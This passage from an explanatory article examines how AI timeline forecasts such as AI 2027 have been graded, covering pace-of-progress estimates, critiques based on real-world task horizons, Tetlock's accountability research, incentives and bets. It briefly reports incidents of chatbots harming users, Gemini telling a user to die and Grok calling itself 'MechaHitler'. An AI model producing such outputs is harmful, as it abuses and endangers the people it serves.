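The third step produces a multiplier called the pace of progress. At 1x, events are on the scenario's schedule, and at 0.5x they are moving half as fast. For example, AI 2027 came out in early April 2025, and its scenario has valuations reaching $500 billion in June, a little over two months later. OpenAI reached that valuation in October, about six months after publication, so on this measure reality moved at roughly 0.4x.

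The authors published their first grading in February 2026, and found that quantitative measures overall had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace.

| Measure | AI 2027 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualized revenue, late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's valuation reaches $500 billion | June 2025 | By October 2025 |
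| Leading US company's head start over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

Progress on SWE-bench was surprisingly slow, according to the authors, and respondents to a separate forecasting survey had overestimated it too. AI was also speeding up research on AI software by much less than predicted. Computing power was mostly on pace, but the authors thought no company had done a training run much larger than the one for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025. They stressed that this was a guess, because companies reveal so little about their training runs.

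They also checked the story's text and judged most of it to be on pace. In the scenario's mid-2025, companies advertise AI agents that can order a burrito, but few people use them. OpenAI launched its ChatGPT agent that July with an animation of it booking a trip, and it too struggled to find users. Other predictions were too easy to prove much. The authors admitted this about a passage on how companies train AI to follow written rules, which was already true when they published it.

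AI 2027 predicted no more incidents in late 2025 as extreme as the time Google's Gemini told a user to die. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, started calling itself "MechaHitler". The authors listed this as only a possible counterexample, because a footnote had excluded incidents that users deliberately provoked, and Grok's behaviour was partly provoked and partly spontaneous.

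### How the choice of average moves the date

Seven of the 15 quantitative predictions were about computing power. The mean of all 15 was 75% and the median was 84%, both well above the headline figure of 65%. The authors thought these averages gave too much weight to computing power, because most of their uncertainty is about how capable AI will be with a given amount of it. They therefore averaged within each category and then across categories, which gave results between 58% and 66%.

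The weighting matters. If the seven computing predictions had been exactly on pace, the other eight could have averaged only about 53% and the overall mean would still have been 75%.

The authors turned the pace into a date by stretching out the scenario, which begins in April 2025. In it, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027, a period the authors call the takeoff. That year starts 21 months into the scenario and ends 33 months in. At 65% of the pace, 21 months become about 32 (21 ÷ 0.65) and 33 months become about 51, so the takeoff runs from late 2027 to mid-2029, the range the authors gave. The table shows the same calculation for the other averages.

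| Average | Pace | Takeoff begins | Takeoff ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest of the category averages | 58% | April 2028 | End of 2029 |
| Headline figure | 65% | December 2027 | Mid-2029 |
| Mean of all 15 predictions | 75% | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| Median of all 15 predictions | 84% | May 2027 | July 2028 |

Choosing a different average of the same 15 results can move the projected start of the takeoff by almost a year. To their credit, the authors published all the averages and chose a headline figure that made their scenario look worse than the simple mean would have.

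They also adjusted the stretched dates, because they expected computing power and the number of human researchers to grow more slowly in future. With that adjustment, their model gave mid-2028 to mid-2030, which was still earlier than either Kokotajlo or Lifland expected at the time. The model also left out the possibility that AI would speed up chip design, which would make the dates earlier.

### The August 2026 regrading

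By August 2026 the scenario looked better. Lifland and colleagues put progress at roughly 70–90% of the scenario's pace, depending on which measures they included and how they averaged them. Part of the change came from grading a different list of predictions. They removed the benchmark predictions for mid-2025 and the computing predictions for late 2025 because these were old, and left out the leading Chinese company's computing power for lack of data. They also estimated AI's effect on research separately for public and internal models, instead of using one number for both.

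It is hard to say whether these changes made the scenario look more accurate overall. Dropping the SWE-bench prediction, one of its worst misses, raises the average, but dropping the computing predictions, which had mostly been on pace, should lower it. Either way, subtracting 65% from the new figure doesn't show how much AI progress sped up between February and August.

The authors were pleased with the scenario's early 2026 section, "Coding Automation", but thought the mid-2026 section, "China Wakes Up", was more of a miss. In it, the Chinese government brings the country's AI projects together and prioritizes getting them computing power. The authors aren't experts on China, but thought they would probably have heard if this had happened. The scenario also had the leading US company secure against cybercrime syndicates and disgruntled employees by then, and they doubted that OpenAI or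 Anthropic was. They did better on the gap between Chinese and American models. The scenario put it at about six months, and one analysis of benchmark results found about four, which they suspected was an underestimate.

Their biggest error on a quantitative measure was about how much the public thinks about AI. The survey they had chosen as their test showed no increase, but AI seemed much more prominent to them than it had a year earlier, so they wondered whether they should have chosen a better test.

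The authors converted the new pace into a date as before. At 75%, the 21 months before full coding automation become 28, which gives August 2027, or "mid-2027" in their summary. At 60%, they become 35, which gives early 2028. Kokotajlo gave this method only a little weight and moved his forecast for the automated coder one month earlier because of it.

### The authors as their own graders

The forecasters are grading themselves, as OpenAI is with its research intern. They decided which claims to grade, estimated the results that can't be observed directly, and chose how to average them. This can go wrong even when everyone is candid, as the discussion of public attention shows. A reader of the August update pointed out that people who work on AI risk mostly meet people who are interested in AI, so their impression that the public cared more was less reliable than the survey. One of the forecasters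 agreed that outsiders should trust the survey over the team's impressions. But he also suggested that perhaps they should have excluded public attention, since it doesn't affect how fast AI improves, and noted that excluding it would have made their timelines shorter.

He has a point about relevance. But he made it after the prediction had failed, and nobody seems to have proposed removing revenue, which had done well. The authors could have avoided the problem by listing the measures they would grade, and the weight of each, when they published the scenario.

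AI 2027's authors also revised some of their baselines. After publication, they decided that they had overestimated how much AI was speeding up research in early 2025. Such a revision can change a forecast's grade. Suppose a forecaster thinks the speed-up is 1.3x and predicts that it will reach 1.5x within a year, but later decides that it was 1.1x at the start and 1.3x at the deadline. The speed-up grew by the predicted amount, but measured from the original baseline it didn't grow at all. Something like this happened when AI 2027's research speed-up was graded at just 17% of the predicted pace. Kokotajlo has said that this was harsh, because the speed-up grew at about the expected rate but was lower throughout. A critic could answer that the level matters more than the growth rate, since it determines how much research AI is actually doing.

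The baseline for SWE-bench is also disputed. The authors said the best score was 72% when the scenario began, but a commenter in the 2025 thread *tdko's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, put it at about 64%. AI gained 2.5 of the 13 points predicted (19%) using the authors' baseline, or 10.5 of 21 (50%) using the commenter's.

Outsiders who grade the scenario also disagree widely, so having someone else grade it wouldn't remove the need for judgement. In autumn 2025, the forum post *Checking in on AI-2027* concluded that progress was about one month behind the scenario, because essentially all the events predicted for August had happened by the end of September. That is roughly 80% of the predicted pace. At about the same time, Greenblatt estimated that AI in October was at the level predicted for June, which is roughly 40% of the predicted pace. Stretching the scenario's timeline to match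 each pace gives starting dates for the takeoff that are more than two years apart.

Even with impartial graders, the method would have another weakness, because it assumes that reality will keep the same pace relative to the scenario. In February, the research speed-up was the component furthest behind schedule. In November, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was speeding up AI progress five months ahead of the scenario. These are slightly different quantities, but nobody extrapolating February's pace would have expected the November result. Either AI became much more useful to researchers within nine months, or one of the estimates was badly wrong.

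The early predictions are also the least distinctive. Until 2027, the scenario mostly describes AI companies growing and their products improving, which many people who reject its conclusion also expected. Their disagreement is about what happens once AI can do most of the coding. They could think reality is exactly on schedule so far and still expect progress to stall at the point where the scenario has it taking off. The project's members acknowledged something close to this in February, when they guessed it would be hard to be very confident by the end of 2026 about whether the takeoff would begin in 2027.

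In the scenario, the leading company reaches $55 billion in annualized revenue in 2026, and AI makes research on AI software 1.9 times as fast by the end of that year. On the central path of the scenario's original model, AI can by then complete coding tasks that take a person about three working weeks, with an 80% success rate. These forecasts are better tests than most of those for 2025, though outsiders can still only estimate the speed-up.

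### Naam's objection

Ramez Naam, a futurist and science-fiction writer, thinks the project is grading the scenario against the wrong evidence. He had already expressed scepticism about self-improving AI in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* in September 2026. In November he argued in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that benchmarks consist of tasks a computer can mark as right or wrong, and that real work is much messier. He thinks forecasters should instead use the data OpenAI and Google have begun publishing on how their own staff use AI.

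Naam's argument is about time horizons. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a person would need, that AI can complete at a given success rate. He calculated that AI succeeds 80% of the time on real tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He adjusted the OpenAI figure upward to allow for ambiguous or impossible tasks and faults in the tools. Estimates based on benchmark scores would be 41 times longer for Google and 33 times longer for OpenAI. He found that the original AI 2027 scenario overestimated the time horizon on real tasks by a factor of more than 100.

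Some of that gap was expected. METR times generally skilled programmers, and someone who already knows the project may be up to ten times faster. Naam acknowledges that AI 2027 warned of a large difference between benchmarks and real work. AI 2027 also made its prediction on METR's scale, so testing it on a different one is a little unfair. But Naam's ratios imply that the scenario was also ahead of the benchmark-based estimates, by a factor of at least two or three, and that part of the miss is measured on the scale the forecast used.

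A gap of this size needn't matter for long if AI keeps improving exponentially. Even a 100-fold difference is only about seven doublings, as Naam notes, and AI would close it in two to three years if time horizons double every four or five months. His more serious claim is therefore that OpenAI's real-world 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than either AI 2027 or METR's trend implied. If he is right, the scenario is falling further behind every month, and a fixed multiplier can't correct for the growing gap.

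The choice of 80% matters a great deal here. The November edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives success rates for research tasks that AI agents did on their own:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

In October, the agents succeeded more often on the longer tasks than they had in March on tasks half as long. METR estimates time horizons by fitting an S-shaped curve to success rates at different task lengths. Fitting such a curve to these four numbers gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and two and a quarter hours in October, doubling about every five months. The 80% horizon on the same curves rose only from about 13 minutes to 16. These estimates are rough, because two data points for each month are too few to check whether the curve fits, and the 80% figures lie far outside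 the range of the data. Still, agents seem to have improved a lot on long tasks without becoming much more reliable on short ones.

On these numbers, Naam could be right about the 80% horizon while the 50% horizon showed fast exponential growth. Which horizon matters more depends on the work. An engineer can use an agent that fails half the time if the failures are easy to spot, but a company that wanted to do without engineers would need a far more reliable one.

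OpenAI's data also have a problem that benchmarks avoid. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), on the Russian technology site ixbt.com, reports OpenAI's warning that staff may have changed which tasks they give agents as the models improved. If the tasks are now harder but the same length, the success rates understate the improvement. Success also depends on the kind of task. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models.

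Greenblatt had given a much smaller estimate of the gap before Naam's post. In Redwood Research's article on easy-to-verify software tasks, he wrote that time horizons on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies looked two or three times shorter than on METR's tests, and that the gap didn't seem to be growing rapidly. He was discussing horizons at 50% reliability, which may explain some, but probably not all, of the difference between his estimate and Naam's 33x.

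The AI Futures Project's November update came out before Naam's post, but it rests on evidence that conflicts with his view. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, a podcast episode about METR's report, Rodriguez says the investigators ruled out extra computing power as the explanation for Anthropic's faster progress. Naam replies that much of Anthropic's publicly visible acceleration came from catching up with its rivals. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it. METR wrote that much of the evidence it had to withhold was open to several plausible interpretations, and that its researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to put it together.

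Better benchmarks may not settle the matter soon. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes METR's latest tests of public models, and the rest of its title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The most useful evidence would be success rates on real tasks at Anthropic, broken down by task length and month, as OpenAI's are. Anthropic hasn't published them in that detail, which Naam calls irresponsible for a company that expects AI to double its pace of progress soon.

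## What accountability does to forecasters

The argument for publishing dated predictions depends on the idea that forecasters do better work when they know someone will check it. The psychologist Philip Tetlock has tested versions of this idea for decades, mostly on forecasts about world politics, and his research supports part of it. Forecasters who get frequent scores on many questions seem to improve, but people who have to defend a view they have already announced often work harder at defending it.

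### Experts with nothing at stake

Tetlock's book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) measured how well experts forecast when they had little at stake, using about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts. Tetlock had to promise them anonymity before they would take part, and he announced no winners or losers, as he, Mellers and colleagues explain in *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014). A typical question offered three outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election, and the expert divided ten points among them.

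In *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, a review of the book, Collins writes that the experts Tetlock studied barely beat a strategy of giving every outcome a one-third chance. They did much better than undergraduates but worse than simple formulas that assumed the recent past would continue. Popular accounts turned this into the claim that experts forecast no better than chimps throwing darts. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) reject that summary in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*. They also point out that the main study covered events one, three or five years away, so it couldn't show that longer forecasts are futile.

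The experts' style of thinking predicted their accuracy better than their experience did. Tetlock called those who applied one big idea to everything "hedgehogs" and those who combined many smaller ideas "foxes", and the foxes forecast better. Foxes also changed their minds more when an outcome surprised them. They moved about 59% as far as their own earlier probabilities implied they should, and hedgehogs moved 19%. Some experts who had been wrong excused the error by saying that the event had nearly happened or would still happen eventually. Forecasters whose predicted date for AGI passes can also say that it will still happen eventually.

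Because the experts were anonymous, the study provides little evidence about public accountability. It does suggest that writing down a number isn't enough to make people learn from a wrong forecast.

Tetlock asked experts how likely Canada was to break up, then split the possible outcomes into more detailed stories and asked for the probability of each. The experts' original probabilities added up to 100%, but their probabilities for the detailed stories added up to 158% on average, and to 209% among the foxes. Even after the foxes adjusted their numbers to add up to 100%, their forecasts were only as accurate as the hedgehogs'. Writing a detailed scenario like AI 2027 could therefore make its authors too confident in it, and promising to grade it later wouldn't necessarily correct that.

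### The Good Judgment Project

In 2011, a US intelligence research agency began a tournament in which five research teams competed to forecast world events. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers helped lead the winning team, the Good Judgment Project. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the experiments the team ran during the first two years of the tournament, using 199 questions.

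The researchers randomly assigned most forecasters to work alone or in teams, and to receive either about 45 minutes of training or none. The training taught them to start from how often similar events had happened, to average several estimates and to watch for overconfidence. After the first year, the researchers put the top 2% into teams of their own and called them superforecasters. The table gives average Brier scores for the second year, grouped by when people made their forecasts. The project used a version of the score that runs from 0 to 2, on which someone who always says 50% scores 0.5.

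| Forecasters | First week of a question | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| In teams, no training | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| In teams, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

Training and teamwork both helped overall. The superforecasters did far better than everyone else, and their results didn't fall back towards the average in the second year, as they would have if the first year had been luck. They also worked much harder, making 7.8 forecasts per question, compared with 1.4 for people working alone. *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015), which analysed 743 of the participants, found that people who frequently updated their forecasts tended to be more accurate.

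The researchers scored everyone in these experiments, including the people without training or teams, so the differences in the table don't measure the effect of scoring. Participants' pay didn't depend on accuracy, although the best forecasters in each group saw their names on a leaderboard. The experiments are still often cited as proof that keeping score makes people better forecasters.

### An experiment on accountability itself

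People can be held accountable for their results (outcome accountability) or for how they reached a decision (process accountability). *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviewed the research on when accountability reduces bias, has no effect or makes it worse. For many years the research favoured process accountability, because people who feared a bad result often became anxious and stuck to failing plans. Most of that evidence came from single laboratory sessions, in which participants had no time to learn from their results.

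In its fourth season, in 2014 and 2015, the Good Judgment Project compared two kinds of accountability over ten months, with 1,850 people and 137 questions. It told one group that only accuracy counted. It judged a second group on method, using other forecasters' ratings of their written reasoning and signs of diligence such as how often they updated their forecasts. A third group's score was half accuracy and half method.

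The group that answered for accuracy did best. When the researchers averaged each group's forecasts, the Brier score was 0.28 for that group, 0.30 for the mixed group and 0.33 for the group judged on method. The accuracy group's advantage over the method group grew during the season, which suggests that people were learning from their results. However, the method group wrote more persuasive explanations. Other forecasters changed their estimates after reading 10.6% of them, compared with 8.2% of the accuracy group's, but the changes didn't improve accuracy any more than those prompted by the accuracy group's explanations.

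The researchers also ran a group that received no scores, and its averaged forecasts scored 0.41. This is the project's closest comparison to a direct test of the premise, and the difference from 0.28 is large. But it is weaker than the other comparisons because the researchers recruited the unscored forecasters separately and didn't train them. Training probably doesn't explain the difference, since trained and untrained people who were accountable for accuracy did about equally well when the researchers averaged their forecasts, but the two groups may have differed in other ways.

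*Accounting For The Situational Context Of Accountability* (2017), a dissertation that Tetlock supervised, found in experiments that accountability generally didn't improve judgement on highly random or politically charged tasks, and sometimes made it worse. AGI forecasting is arguably both highly random and politically charged.

### Defending a date in public

Tetlock told Government Executive (2017) that most forms of accountability don't improve judgement. Accountability helps only when people know they will answer to an audience they respect but whose views they don't know, and feel no pressure to justify what they said or did before.

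Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, tested how accountability affects people's thinking. People who knew what their audience thought, and hadn't yet committed themselves, moved towards the audience's view. Uncommitted people who didn't know the audience's view thought in more complex and self-critical ways. People who had already committed themselves spent their effort justifying their position.

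A forecaster who publishes a date for AGI is usually in a bad position to benefit from accountability. Before publication, the forecaster probably knows what friends and colleagues think about AI and has a reason to agree with them. Afterwards, the forecaster has a public commitment to defend. This doesn't necessarily make the forecaster stubborn, but it adds a pressure that a private forecast doesn't. Any care that accountability encourages therefore has to come mostly before publication, while the forecaster is still deciding what to say.

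Blame can also push people from one error into the opposite one. *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2011) describes how agencies are blamed both for missing threats and for warning of threats that turned out not to exist. An agency that has just been blamed for a false alarm has a reason to play down the next threat. If AGI doesn't arrive in 2027, people who named that year will have a similar reason to choose their next date to avoid blame rather than to be accurate.

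### Short questions and long ones

The Good Judgment Project's questions stayed open for 102 days on average. In the accountability experiment, forecasters who were held accountable for accuracy received new scores about three times a month. Someone who forecasts AGI may wait years for one score, and by then they can't apply the lesson to another forecast of the same event.

There is little evidence on long-range forecasts. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker, studied old forecasts that looked ten or more years ahead. *How feasible is long range forecasting* reports that it was hard to learn much from them because many were too vague to judge and few came with probabilities.

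Tetlock and his colleagues scored some forecasts after 25 years. In 1988 and 1997, they asked small groups of forecasters which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers, and in 1997 they also asked which borders would change. By 2022 they could check the answers. Specialists in nuclear proliferation had an average Brier score of 0.034, on a 0-to-1 scale where lower is better, compared with 0.057 for other forecasters. Specialists in borders and secession did no better than anyone else.

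These results show that some long-range forecasts are possible, but the samples were tiny, with 13 people in the first round and 34 in the second. The researchers also chose subjects that change slowly. About 12% of the nuclear questions ended in a change of status within 25 years, so a forecaster could start from how rarely such changes happen. People forecasting AGI have no past cases from which to estimate such a rate.

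AI forecasters can get the frequent feedback that seems to help by forecasting things like benchmark scores and revenue over the next year. But this trains them to forecast benchmarks and revenue, and they might get good at that without getting any better at saying what follows from those numbers.

### How AI forecasters have done

The AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, asked people around the start of 2025 to forecast where AI would be at the end of the year. Epoch AI, a research group, worked with the AI Digest and the AI Futures Project to analyse the answers. The 421 forecasters were mostly early in their careers and expected advanced AI soon. Half of them thought that by 2030 there would be machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

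Forecasters could also give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. Over many questions, about 80% of a well-calibrated group's ranges should contain the result.

| Measure, end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result | Ranges containing the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
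| Cybench (cybersecurity problems) | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.625% | 73% |

The survey supports only half of the claim that believers in fast AI progress overestimate benchmarks and underestimate real use. The median forecast was too high on one benchmark, too low on two and almost exactly right on the other two. The revenue forecast was too low by nearly half, perhaps partly because the survey gave an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion instead of about $6.4 billion. But many forecasters expected revenue to double or triple, and even tripling the correct figure would have given only $19.2 billion.

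The forecasters also underestimated a danger. They gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for the risk of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from medium to high, and it did.

Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 scored about the same on the research benchmarks as those who expected them later. The later group did slightly better, but the difference could easily be chance. A year of scores therefore gave readers almost no reason to prefer one group's AGI dates to the other's. Epoch suggests this is because people can agree about benchmarks while disagreeing about how much benchmarks matter.

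Forecasters who weren't chosen for their interest in AI underestimated it more consistently. The Forecasting Research Institute, a group that Tetlock belongs to, ran a tournament in 2022 on threats to humanity. In *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025), the institute checked the forecasts that had come due. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the subject experts 8.6%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached that standard in July 2025. The superforecasters and experts had also underestimated scores on several AI benchmarks. In 2026 the institute reported that recent benchmark results suggested the median expert on its newer AI panel was substantially underestimating progress too.

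Predictions that people volunteer tend to err in the other direction. Jessica Taylor's *2025 in AI predictions* found that the ones she graded mostly overestimated AI. She warned that this was partly a selection effect, since people who expect AI to be impressive soon are more likely to announce it. Surveys also include predictions from people who would not have volunteered them.

#### Whether they changed their minds

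The most direct evidence, from the institute's 2022 tournament, isn't encouraging. Specialists and superforecasters spent four months discussing existential risks, with incentives to share their best arguments. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side materially changed the other's views. But most of the questions hadn't been settled yet, so the tournament tested the effect of argument rather than of results. The 2025 check found no clear connection between people's short-run accuracy and their long-run worry, so it gave neither side an obvious reason to concede.

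Epoch's analysis of the AI Digest survey argues that forecasters shouldn't change their minds much over the miss on SWE-bench, but that the revenue figures suggest AI may be an even bigger deal than they thought. The analysis doesn't track how individual forecasters responded to their scores.

Forecasters differ in how they respond to being wrong. Taylor marked one of her own predictions false and said she had underestimated progress in language models. Elon Musk claimed that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by 2025, then later predicted that digital superintelligence would arrive in 2025 or else "next year for sure". Forecasters may not learn much from a wrong prediction if it has no consequences for them.

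### How reputation distorts a forecast

Forecasters care about their reputations as well as accuracy. *The Strategy of Professional Forecasting* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) shows that concern for reputation can push forecasts in opposite directions, depending on what the audience rewards.

In one model, a forecaster wants only to look well informed. Suppose the consensus date for AGI is 2040 and she has private evidence that points to 2030. If she trusts both equally, her honest forecast is 2035. An audience that expects honesty will work backwards from 2035 and conclude that her evidence pointed to 2030. Once AGI arrives, the audience will judge her evidence by how close 2030 was. But she expects AGI around 2035, so she would like the audience to think her evidence pointed to 2035. She can give that impression by announcing a date halfway between 2035 and 2040, or about 2037. Her wish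 to look well informed is enough to move her announcement from her real belief towards the consensus.

If an audience expects a forecaster to shade her forecast to protect her reputation, it will adjust for that, which gives her a reason to shade it further. Ottaviani and Sørensen found that the process ends with forecasts that are unshaded but imprecise. She can credibly tell people that AGI will come earlier than most of them think, but not that it will come in 2035. In this model, concern for reputation produces the kind of vagueness that dated forecasts are supposed to replace.

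Their other model is a contest in which only the best forecast wins anything. Suppose ten forecasters compete for a prize by naming the period when AGI will arrive, and those who are right share it. All ten think there is a 50% chance that it will arrive in the 2030s and a 10% chance in 2027. If nine of them name the 2030s, the tenth can join them and expect 5% of the prize (50% × 1/10). If the tenth names 2027 instead, they can expect 10%, because they would not have to share the prize. In the full model, forecasters exaggerate whatever their private evidence suggests, since there are fewer rivals further from the consensus.

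Philip Tetlock said in *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'* (Knowledge at Wharton) that diffidence is the wrong strategy for an expert who wants a lot of media attention. His book found a mild tendency for better-known experts to be less accurate, according to *Foxes vs Hedgehogs*.

Publishing a Brier score doesn't remove these distortions if readers ignore it. Readers tend to remember who predicted the big event or who was embarrassingly wrong, and a forecaster who knows this may still publish a probability different from the one they believe.

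### Trusting someone after one famous hit

In *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (2010), Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang tested whether people who correctly predict surprising events are good forecasters. They used a model, laboratory experiments and economists' forecasts from a *Wall Street Journal* survey. The economists who were better at predicting extreme outcomes tended to be worse forecasters overall.

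Suppose ten out of a hundred forecasters predict a breakthrough every year, whatever the evidence. The other ninety are careful, and one in ten of them predicts a breakthrough when one is coming. When a breakthrough happens, ten reckless forecasters and nine careful ones can say they predicted it. A reader who picks one of the nineteen at random is more likely than not to get someone who predicts a breakthrough every year.

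A famous correct prediction is sometimes evidence of bad judgement, but not always, so it is a reason to check the forecaster's full record. A record of predicting breakthroughs in many years when none came suggests a reckless forecaster. Kokotajlo's 2021 post is more useful than a single correct prediction because it contains many predictions, including some that failed.

If AGI arrives in 2027, some of the people who predicted that year will have reasoned well, and others will have been saying "next year" for a long time. Readers could tell them apart by checking their forecasts for earlier years and whether they gave 2027 a probability of 20% or 95%.

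### Social rewards for short timelines

Taylor, who graded the predictions for 2025, argued in a 2019 essay, *The AI Timelines Scam*, that social and financial incentives push people towards short timelines. If AGI is near, AI companies deserve investment, and people who work on AI safety deserve donations and attention. Someone who thinks AGI is far away has less reason to ask for money or attention. She compared the situation to the 1980s, when Japan's Fifth Generation computer project attracted large sums for AI that didn't live up to its promises. Incentives can have this effect without anyone lying, as long as people who sincerely expect AGI soon get more funding and a larger audience.

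The argument is a reason not to simply count how many people in AI expect AGI soon. It can't show that those people are wrong, since a claim can be both profitable and true. AI has also improved much faster since 2019 than many sceptics expected, and the prediction Taylor marked as false was one of her own, in which she had expected too little progress.

Forecasters' incentives also vary with whom they want to impress. The long defence in the 2016 post that Toner recalls suggests that writers then had to excuse a short timeline. Sceptics have an audience too, and Marcus has built much of his public profile on doubting claims about AI. Dated forecasts help because readers can check them without working out the forecaster's motives.

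### Bets

A bet makes a forecaster pay for being wrong, and its odds give some indication of what each side believes. Scott Alexander made a small bet in 2022, three years before AI 2027 was published. A reader called Vitor doubted that image generators would soon handle detailed prompts, such as a woman in a library with a raven on her shoulder holding a key in its beak. Alexander bet that by June 2025 an AI would get at least three of five such prompts right, given ten attempts at each. Three months later he announced that he had won. Readers objected that the pictures didn't match the prompts, and he withdrew the claim. In 2025, after a later model had succeeded, he declared victory in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*. Alexander had an interest in declaring victory, but the deadline and the five prompts made his early claim easy to challenge.

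Marcus has a larger bet with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher. They agreed at the end of 2024 on ten tasks, from following the plot of a new film to making a scientific discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize. If AI can do at least eight by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. If it can't, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses.

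At those odds, Brundage should expect to come out ahead only if he is more than about 91% confident (20,000/22,000). Marcus could expect to come out ahead even if he thought Brundage had a 90% chance of being right. If money is the only motive, the bet commits Brundage to a strong claim and Marcus to a very weak one. But both men also got publicity from it, and neither will keep the winnings.

The bet is still open. Marcus separately predicted that no single system would do more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025, and Taylor graded that prediction correct. She thought AI could perhaps pass the reading comprehension task.

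Tamay Besiroglu bet the mathematician Daniel Litt that by about 2030, AI will be able to write number theory papers good enough for the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, for no more than $100,000 each. Litt gave him three-to-one odds, so Besiroglu can expect to profit if he thinks the chance is above 25%. A reader who saw only that he had bet on AI would probably assume he was more confident than that.

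Some bets seem to change minds. In January 2023, the economist Bryan Caplan bet Matthew Barnett that no AI would be able to get As on at least five out of six of his exams by 2029. Two months later, GPT-4 got an A on one of them. Caplan wrote that AI enthusiasts had raised false alarms for decades but were right about GPT-4.

#### Why a bet on catastrophe is hard to collect

Caplan also has a bet with Yudkowsky about the end of the world. Yudkowsky couldn't collect his winnings if AI killed everyone, so Caplan paid him $100 in advance in 2017. If humans are still living on the Earth's surface on 1 January 2030, Yudkowsky must pay Caplan $200, adjusted for inflation.

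This arrangement works like a loan. Doubling money in 13 years is a return of about 5.5% a year above inflation, and someone who badly wanted to borrow $100 might accept those terms without believing in the catastrophe at all. Suppose Yudkowsky could borrow elsewhere at 2% above inflation. He would owe about $129 in 2030 instead of $200, and would repay neither if AI killed everyone, so the ordinary loan would be cheaper however likely he thought the catastrophe was. The bet is the better deal only if an ordinary loan would cost him more than about 5.5% above inflation, so the terms alone are weak evidence of how likely he thinks the catastrophe is. Caplan also has to trust that Yudkowsky will be able to pay, and few people would lend a large sum for 13 years to someone who expects never to repay it.

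In 2020, Kokotajlo asked on LessWrong how he could bet on short timelines. He explained that money would be useful to him only while people could still affect how AI turned out. A bet that paid out later was worth nothing to him, whatever the odds, and if he wanted money sooner he could take out a cheap loan. He mainly wanted knowledge and help, and he didn't think he could buy them.

Even a good outcome would complicate bets on AGI, because if AGI made everyone rich, an extra $1,000 would matter less to the winner than when he made the bet. People who expect AGI soon might therefore demand better odds than their beliefs alone would justify, and a sceptic could mistake this for a lack of conviction. Bets on earlier milestones, such as how well AI does on exams or image prompts, mostly avoid the problem because the winner can still collect and spend the money.

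The AI 2027 authors invited people to bet against them, and offered bounties for errors and thousands of dollars in prizes for alternative scenarios. A bounty is a weaker penalty than a bet, because the authors choose what to pay for and don't lose money just because AGI is late. But it gives critics a reason to look for mistakes right away, while the authors can still correct them.

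## How near-dated scenarios stated their uncertainty

The odds of a bet suggest how confident each side is. A scenario follows a single course of events, so its authors have to explain outside the story how likely they think it is. Kokotajlo, Aschenbrenner and the AI Futures Project put that explanation in different places, and readers didn't always find it.

### *What 2026 Looks Like*

Kokotajlo wrote this essay in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out. He guessed what would happen in the next year, then used that guess as the starting point for the year after, and continued until he reached 2026. He said in an interview, Collier's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (2026), that he had never been confident everything in the story would happen.

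The essay's errors about chip export controls, Diplomacy and propaganda are well known. The table gives some of its other predictions.

| Year | Prediction | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | AI revenue is high enough to repay training costs within about a year | Right, according to Collier |
| 2024 | Nobody trains substantially bigger models | Disputed |
| 2024 | The chip shortage eases as new factories open | The shortage got worse, and most new factories were late |
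| 2024 | Hype fades and chatbots gain users more slowly | Wrong |
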